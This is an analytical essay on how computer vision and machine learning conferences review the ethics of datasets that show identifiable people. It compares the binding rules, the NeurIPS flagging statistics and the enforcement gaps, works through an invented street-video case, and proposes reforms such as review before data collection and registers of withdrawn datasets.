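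An automatic check tests whether the file is valid, the fields are present and the data is accessible. Reviewers then judge whether the answers are adequate. They should let authors fix small gaps and report serious ones to the area chair. Placeholder text can lead to desk rejection. In 2026, NeurIPS desk-rejected some papers before reviewers saw them because they clearly failed to provide a valid file.

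Most of these fields require disclosure. Someone can complete the field for social effects by writing that a dataset could help police track protesters and describing some attempt to prevent it. A reviewer may then flag the paper, but the track has no rule disqualifying it for such an answer.

The track's advice on licences is also hard to reconcile with the code. Under the code, a licence should state a dataset's intended use and limits, to prevent misuse. The hosting guidelines recommend open licences, and for sensitive data a licence "as open as possible given the constraints". A creator could therefore cite the code to justify a licence that forbids tracking people in public, and a reviewer who prefers fewer conditions could object by citing the hosting guidelines.

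Conferences welcome a training-only dataset if its makers show that it improves results on a stated task or measure. The makers of a new face dataset could show that systems trained on it recognise people more accurately or treat different groups more equally. Authors can't just claim that the data might be useful, so if they choose accuracy, a successful paper will also show how well the dataset works for identifying people.

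### Which rules are binding

The table lists the main rules for 2026 and, for WACV, 2027. "Explain" means authors may depart from the rule if they give a good reason.

| Rule | Conference | Status | Who decides | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get IRB approval for new data about people, or describe the safeguards | CVPR, WACV | Mandatory, but a description is enough | Programme chairs, with advice from an ethics committee at CVPR | Rejection, in exceptional cases |
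| State ethics approval or exemption, and informed consent | ECCV | Mandatory for studies with human participants | Not specified | Removal from the conference and proceedings |
| Check consent in somebody else's public dataset | CVPR, WACV | Advisory | Authors | None |
| Discuss possible harms, including surveillance | CVPR | Advisory | Reviewers, who may credit a good discussion | None for leaving it out |
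| Avoid withdrawn datasets | CVPR, WACV | Avoid or explain | Programme chairs | Close scrutiny, possible rejection |
| Avoid withdrawn datasets, except for audits | NeurIPS | Part of the code | Programme chairs | Rejection or later penalties |
| Don't demand comparisons on withdrawn datasets | CVPR, WACV | Mandatory for reviewers and area chairs | Not specified | None specified |
| Obtain explicit consent for new data about people | NeurIPS | Obtain or explain | Programme chairs, after any ethics review | Rejection or later penalties |
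| Follow an ethics reviewer's recommendations | NeurIPS | Advisory | Area chair and programme chairs | None automatically |
| Release a dataset claimed as a contribution | CVPR, WACV | Expected by the final version | Reviewers and area chairs | No credit for the dataset |
| Release the dataset in a dataset paper | ECCV | Mandatory, with access forms allowed | Programme committee | Removal from the proceedings |
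| Release the dataset in a dataset paper | NeurIPS | Mandatory, with restricted access only in exceptional cases | Track organisers | Desk rejection or later removal |
| Provide a complete Croissant file | NeurIPS dataset track | Mandatory | Track organisers and area chairs | Desk rejection or rejection |

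## What conference review catches and misses

Conferences can reject a paper on ethical grounds but, judging by the published figures, they rarely do. NeurIPS has released the most data, mainly for 2020 to 2022. The vision conferences have released almost none, so outsiders can't tell how well they enforce their rules on pictures of people.

### How often ethics review stops a paper

NeurIPS tried out ethics review in 2020 with a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. They assessed only flagged papers that also had strong technical reviews, and there were 13 of these. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, according to the organisers' account in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Some authors had to remove problematic datasets. (*Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022), a study of the process, states that NeurIPS couldn't reject a paper solely on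 ethical grounds that year, but VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reports four ethical rejections.)

At NeurIPS 2021, every flagged paper qualified for ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight of these, and all eight met the conditions. It rejected one because its authors couldn't realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due. The new dataset track joined the process late. Ten of its papers were flagged, and one was rejected partly on ethical grounds.

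The table shows the figures for NeurIPS. The 2021 row covers only the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Papers flagged | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not stated | 13 reviewed | 7 | 4 |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | Not stated | Not stated |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | Not stated | Not stated |

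*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the dataset track. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave preliminary 2022 figures of 362 and 112 without explaining the difference.

Luccioni and colleagues report that 31 of the 81 flagged papers in the dataset track had a confirmed ethical issue. The issue was minor in two papers and serious in 25. In the other four, it was bad enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's own chairs made the final decisions, which the account doesn't include.

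For later years, even less is public. NeurIPS (2024) published only the number of flags and the number of ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2025) reported 641 ethics reviewers but not how many papers they reviewed. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) describes the dataset track's process at length, including hosting rules, scores and rankings for 1,995 submissions, but does not cover ethics review.

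Other conferences show a similar pattern. NAACL reports that reviewers at its 2021 meeting on language technology sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers to the ethics committee. The conference accepted seven papers conditionally, and NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* explains that most of their authors had to clarify how they had treated human subjects. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR, 2023) had five conditional acceptances and no rejections on ethical grounds. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), 75 of the 391 papers flagged at another language conference needed a full ethics review, and the committee recommended rejecting four.

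NeurIPS set up ethics review mainly to educate authors, so a low rejection rate doesn't prove that the review fails. Some authors improved their papers in response, but authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews that NeurIPS received in 2021, or 31%.

### The missing figures for vision conferences

CVPR introduced ethics rules for its 2022 meeting. According to CVPR (2022), 1,057 of the 8,161 submissions claimed a dataset as a contribution. The conference accepted 334 of these, or 32%, compared with 25% of all submissions. The organisers thanked reviewers for checking for ethics and dataset concerns and said the vast majority of the community had adapted "with ease", but they didn't say how many papers reviewers had flagged.

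The opening slides from CVPR (2023) and the chairs' message in CVPR's *Main Conference Program* (2026) have no ethics figures either. The message does report 16,092 submissions, 25,149 reviewers and 909 area chairs. If CVPR's reviewers had flagged papers in 2026 as often as NeurIPS's did in 2021 and 2024, the ethics committee would have had between 470 and 880 papers to assess in about six weeks, though it may have received far fewer.

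No one has published a count of accepted papers that used DukeMTMC-ReID after CVPR told authors in November 2021 not to use it. Peng and colleagues' count of the dataset's uses stops in 2020. NeurIPS's organisers searched the 2021 submissions for the names of common withdrawn datasets and found papers that reviewers had failed to flag. Bengio and colleagues list the Duke data, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images as examples, but give no numbers.

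Such a count wouldn't be difficult. CVPR's accepted papers are free to read online, so someone could search them for "DukeMTMC" and read the matching papers to see which used the images and which only mentioned them. Comparing the trend with that of another re-identification dataset, such as Market-1501, would help show whether the rule made a difference. Until someone does this, it is unclear whether the best-known ban in the field works.

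### Who notices a problem

Ethics review depends on flags from technical reviewers, who use them inconsistently. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two separate committees to test how much they would agree. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper, but a paper that one committee flagged still had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

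Many flags are also mistaken. Some NeurIPS reviewers flagged papers because they disliked how the authors had presented the results. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without stating an area of concern, and the ethics chairs found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of them. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that reviewers wrongly flag a substantial number of papers just because the papers lack an ethics section.

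Ethics specialists also disagree with each other. Of the papers flagged in 2021, 202 had two ethics reviewers. Based on the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give, both reviewers found no issue in about 35% of these papers, both found an issue in 39%, and they disagreed about the remaining 26%.

Keyword searches are an easy way to find papers that reviewers miss. After its late search in 2021, NeurIPS searched again in 2022, using terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition". Such a search would find most papers on re-identification, regardless of who reviewed them, but it could miss a paper that describes pedestrians as "objects" and never mentions surveillance.

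Because flagging is so uneven, changes in the number of flags are hard to interpret. In the dataset track, the share of flagged papers fell from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023, because submissions more than doubled while the number of flags hardly changed (112 and then 107). NeurIPS took the fall as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the additional papers may have raised fewer problems, or busy reviewers may have flagged less. Across the whole conference, the rate then rose from 3.8% to 5.5% in 2024, which by the same reasoning would mean that researchers were taking ethics less seriously.

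### An invented case

Suppose a university laboratory films a shopping street for a week with six cameras. Software crops images of 3,000 pedestrians from the video, and the researchers check by hand which images show the same person. They put up signs but ask nobody for consent. The university's IRB tells them that filming in a public street doesn't need its approval. They put the video and a preprint online, then submit a paper that presents the video as a new benchmark for person re-identification.

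A year later, another group, which hasn't filmed anybody, trains a more accurate re-identification network on the video and submits a paper about it.

| Conference | The paper that releases the video | The paper that trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Questioned if a reviewer flags it | Passed, if it cites the dataset |
| ECCV | Stopped if it lacks an ethics statement that the rules require, otherwise questioned only if flagged | Probably passed |
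| NeurIPS dataset track or main track | Stopped if reviewers can't get the data, and fairly likely to get an ethics review | Passed, unless a reviewer or a keyword search picks it out |

At CVPR, the laboratory can describe the signs and the board's reply instead of showing an approval. If a reviewer still has doubts and flags the paper, the ethics committee might advise the programme chairs to ask for blurred faces or a fuller account of the risks. The chairs could reject the paper only in exceptional circumstances, and a missing consent form probably isn't exceptional at a conference where re-identification is an ordinary subject. The laboratory also has to release the video by the final deadline to get credit for it.

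The laboratory's best defence at ECCV would be the board's reply. If ECCV treats the pedestrians as human participants, the authors need to report informed consent as well as approval or an exemption. A strict editor could object because nobody on the street gave consent, though a more lenient one could accept that people on a public street aren't study participants.

NeurIPS would examine the video most closely. The authors would have to explain why they didn't ask for consent, describe the risk of misuse in the dataset's description file and give reviewers access to the data. An ethics reviewer might recommend restricting access to approved researchers, which could be hard to reconcile with the dataset track's rule that allows restrictions only in exceptional cases. Given how few dataset papers the ethics chairs objected to in 2022, the video would most likely get through.

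The paper that trains on the video faces far fewer obstacles at all three conferences, even though it is the one that makes pedestrians easier to follow. CVPR tells reviewers not to penalise authors for failing to discuss consent when they use someone else's public dataset. ECCV's rule on human participants would hardly apply to people who had only downloaded files. NeurIPS would expect the authors to respect the licence and think about harm, but its code doesn't rule out re-identification.

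If the laboratory had since withdrawn the video, the rules on withdrawn datasets would apply only if a reviewer knew about the withdrawal and recognised the data.

### Before submission and after publication

In the invented case, anyone could download the video before the first reviewer saw the paper. CVPR lets authors post preprints before and during review, but tells reviewers not to search the web for them to find out who wrote a paper. A reviewer who follows this rule may never learn that the video is already online. Rejecting the paper can deny the laboratory credit, but it can't recover any copies people have already downloaded.

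Authors also routinely resubmit rejected papers to other conferences, workshops or journals. CVPR 2026 rejected about 12,000 submissions, presumably almost all for reasons other than ethics. Its organisers plan to tell the organisers of related conferences how good and how punctual each reviewer was. They could share serious ethical concerns in the same way, as NeurIPS reserves the right to do, but the plan covers only reviewers.

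Harm can also build up over several papers. A camera company could combine the street video, the more accurate network and a third group's method for sharpening images, but no reviewer would see the combination.

Conferences don't track what happens to a dataset after publication. Peng and colleagues examined 41 derivatives of Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, and judged that 21 enabled new applications that could raise ethical concerns. Reviewers of the original papers couldn't have assessed these derivatives because they didn't exist yet. Ethical concerns about LFW and ImageNet arose more than ten years after the datasets were released.

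### Why university review boards don't fill the gap

An IRB can review a project before the cameras start recording, which no conference does. But the Common Rule, the main set of US rules for these boards, was designed to protect the people researchers study. It covers research in which researchers interact with people or obtain identifiable private information. Silent filming on a public street may involve neither, since people there can expect others to see them.

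Research using pictures from the web is even less likely to get a full review, because the rules generally exempt work on identifiable information that is already publicly available. The exemption can cover both the laboratory that scrapes photographs and the group that downloads the resulting dataset. A board may look more closely, but the exemption gives it a reason not to.

Boards also give little consideration to the people a finished system will search for, because under the Common Rule they should not treat the possible long-range effects of applying a study's results as research risks. A board can therefore ask whether someone in the street video might suffer if a stranger recognised them, but it shouldn't ask whether the police might later use the method to follow protesters in another city.

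Many dataset makers don't have to consult an institutional review board (IRB). The US rules apply mainly to federally funded research, and a surveillance company may do no such research. Other countries have different systems, and some researchers have no board to ask. Luccioni and colleagues give this as the reason NeurIPS didn't require authors to use IRBs in 2022, even though questions about consent, privacy and withdrawal from datasets kept coming up.

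### The case for light review

One argument for keeping ethics review light is academic freedom. The blog Computational Complexity accepted that NeurIPS might have had good reasons for its four rejections in 2020, such as breaches of professional ethics. But it warned that such rejections can be hard to distinguish from rejecting papers because someone dislikes their results or questions. A committee hostile to surveillance research could block a paper on tracking pedestrians, and also one that shows how badly a police system performs. The risk is greater when the committee doesn't publish its reasons.

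Many reviewers also lack legal expertise. Only 13 of the 105 ethics reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 covered legal compliance, while reviewers flagged 28 papers in that area. At CVPR 2022, 31% of the technical reviewers were students, who may be good at spotting flaws in an experiment but can't be expected to know how European privacy law treats footage of a shopping street.

Ethics reviewers disagree with one another, which is a further reason for caution about letting their verdicts decide whether a paper gets in. Some authors would lose a publication because of who happened to review it. This already happens with technical reviews, though, and conferences still reject about three-quarters of submissions. Unreliable judgments are a better argument for clearer guidance and a second opinion than for leaving serious problems without consequences.

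Light review may do more by changing what researchers consider normal. Jack Poulson, founder of the industry watchdog Tech Inquiry, thought the 2020 rules were valuable just for getting people to think about the consequences of their work, according to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Luccioni and colleagues prefer guidance to penalties. They report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had set up their own reviews of research projects and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. Orr and Crawford found demand for such guidance when they interviewed dataset creators in 2022. One creator said there were "no real guidelines" for the problems they all faced.

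It is hard to measure whether this has changed how researchers work. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* analyses 231 impact statements and all the publicly available ethics reviews. This is useful for learning how authors and reviewers discuss harm, but a statement written just before a deadline doesn't show that anyone changed the project. The public reviews are also a skewed sample because authors choose whether to release them, and those whose papers drew the harshest criticism have the least reason to.

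Light review seems reasonable for most papers on methods, because reviewers can only guess at later uses and authors can't control them. It is harder to defend for new datasets that show identifiable people. Their authors decide whom to film and whether to release the files, and they can't reverse either decision once others have copies.

### Reforms

Review before collection would help most with the invented example of the street video. A committee could ask for fewer cameras, real consent or a secure archive while the laboratory could still change its plans. A conference could run this review itself by requiring anyone who wants to publish a new dataset of people to submit the plan first. The review could also serve researchers who have no IRB.

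The reviews would take considerable work but would be feasible. If CVPR had sent each of its 1,057 dataset papers from 2022 to two ethics reviewers, with five papers per reviewer, it would have needed about 420 people. NeurIPS found 641 ethics reviewers for 2025, and limiting the requirement to pictures of identifiable people would reduce the number needed. But such a rule would exclude some existing datasets, and researchers could avoid it by publishing elsewhere. As the Duke case showed, someone would also have to compare the released files with the plan.

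Conferences could require authors to list every dataset and pre-trained model they used, including the version and what it was made from. Software could then compare the list with a register of withdrawn datasets. Peng and colleagues compare this to proposals that journals make authors check their references for retracted papers. Bengio and colleagues recommended a systematic search for papers with common ethics problems, and NeurIPS added a list of withdrawn datasets to its guidelines in 2022.

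This reform would take the least effort, and it would find papers that use DukeMTMC-ReID even if reviewers didn't recognise the name. A false declaration would also be easier to punish than an oversight. But the reform would work only if the register covered renamed derivatives, and it wouldn't catch the invented street video, because nobody had withdrawn it.

A conference could contact the creators of each accepted dataset of people, say, two and five years after publication. It could ask whether the data is still available, what others have built from it and whether anyone has complained, then attach a notice to the paper if something has gone wrong. CVPR would have had only 334 dataset papers to follow up from 2022, and most of them probably didn't need checking. It had already collected links to the data.

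Such a notice would have told readers of the DukeMTMC paper about the withdrawal. But dataset creators who kept no record of downloads would have little to report, and a conference whose organisers change every year would need a permanent office to keep asking for reports.

Conferences could make their ethics reviews easier to judge by publishing how many papers reviewers flagged, why, and what the chairs decided. CVPR has taken a similar approach to computing power. In 2026 it invited authors to report how much they had used, appointed a committee to handle the results and promised a full report.
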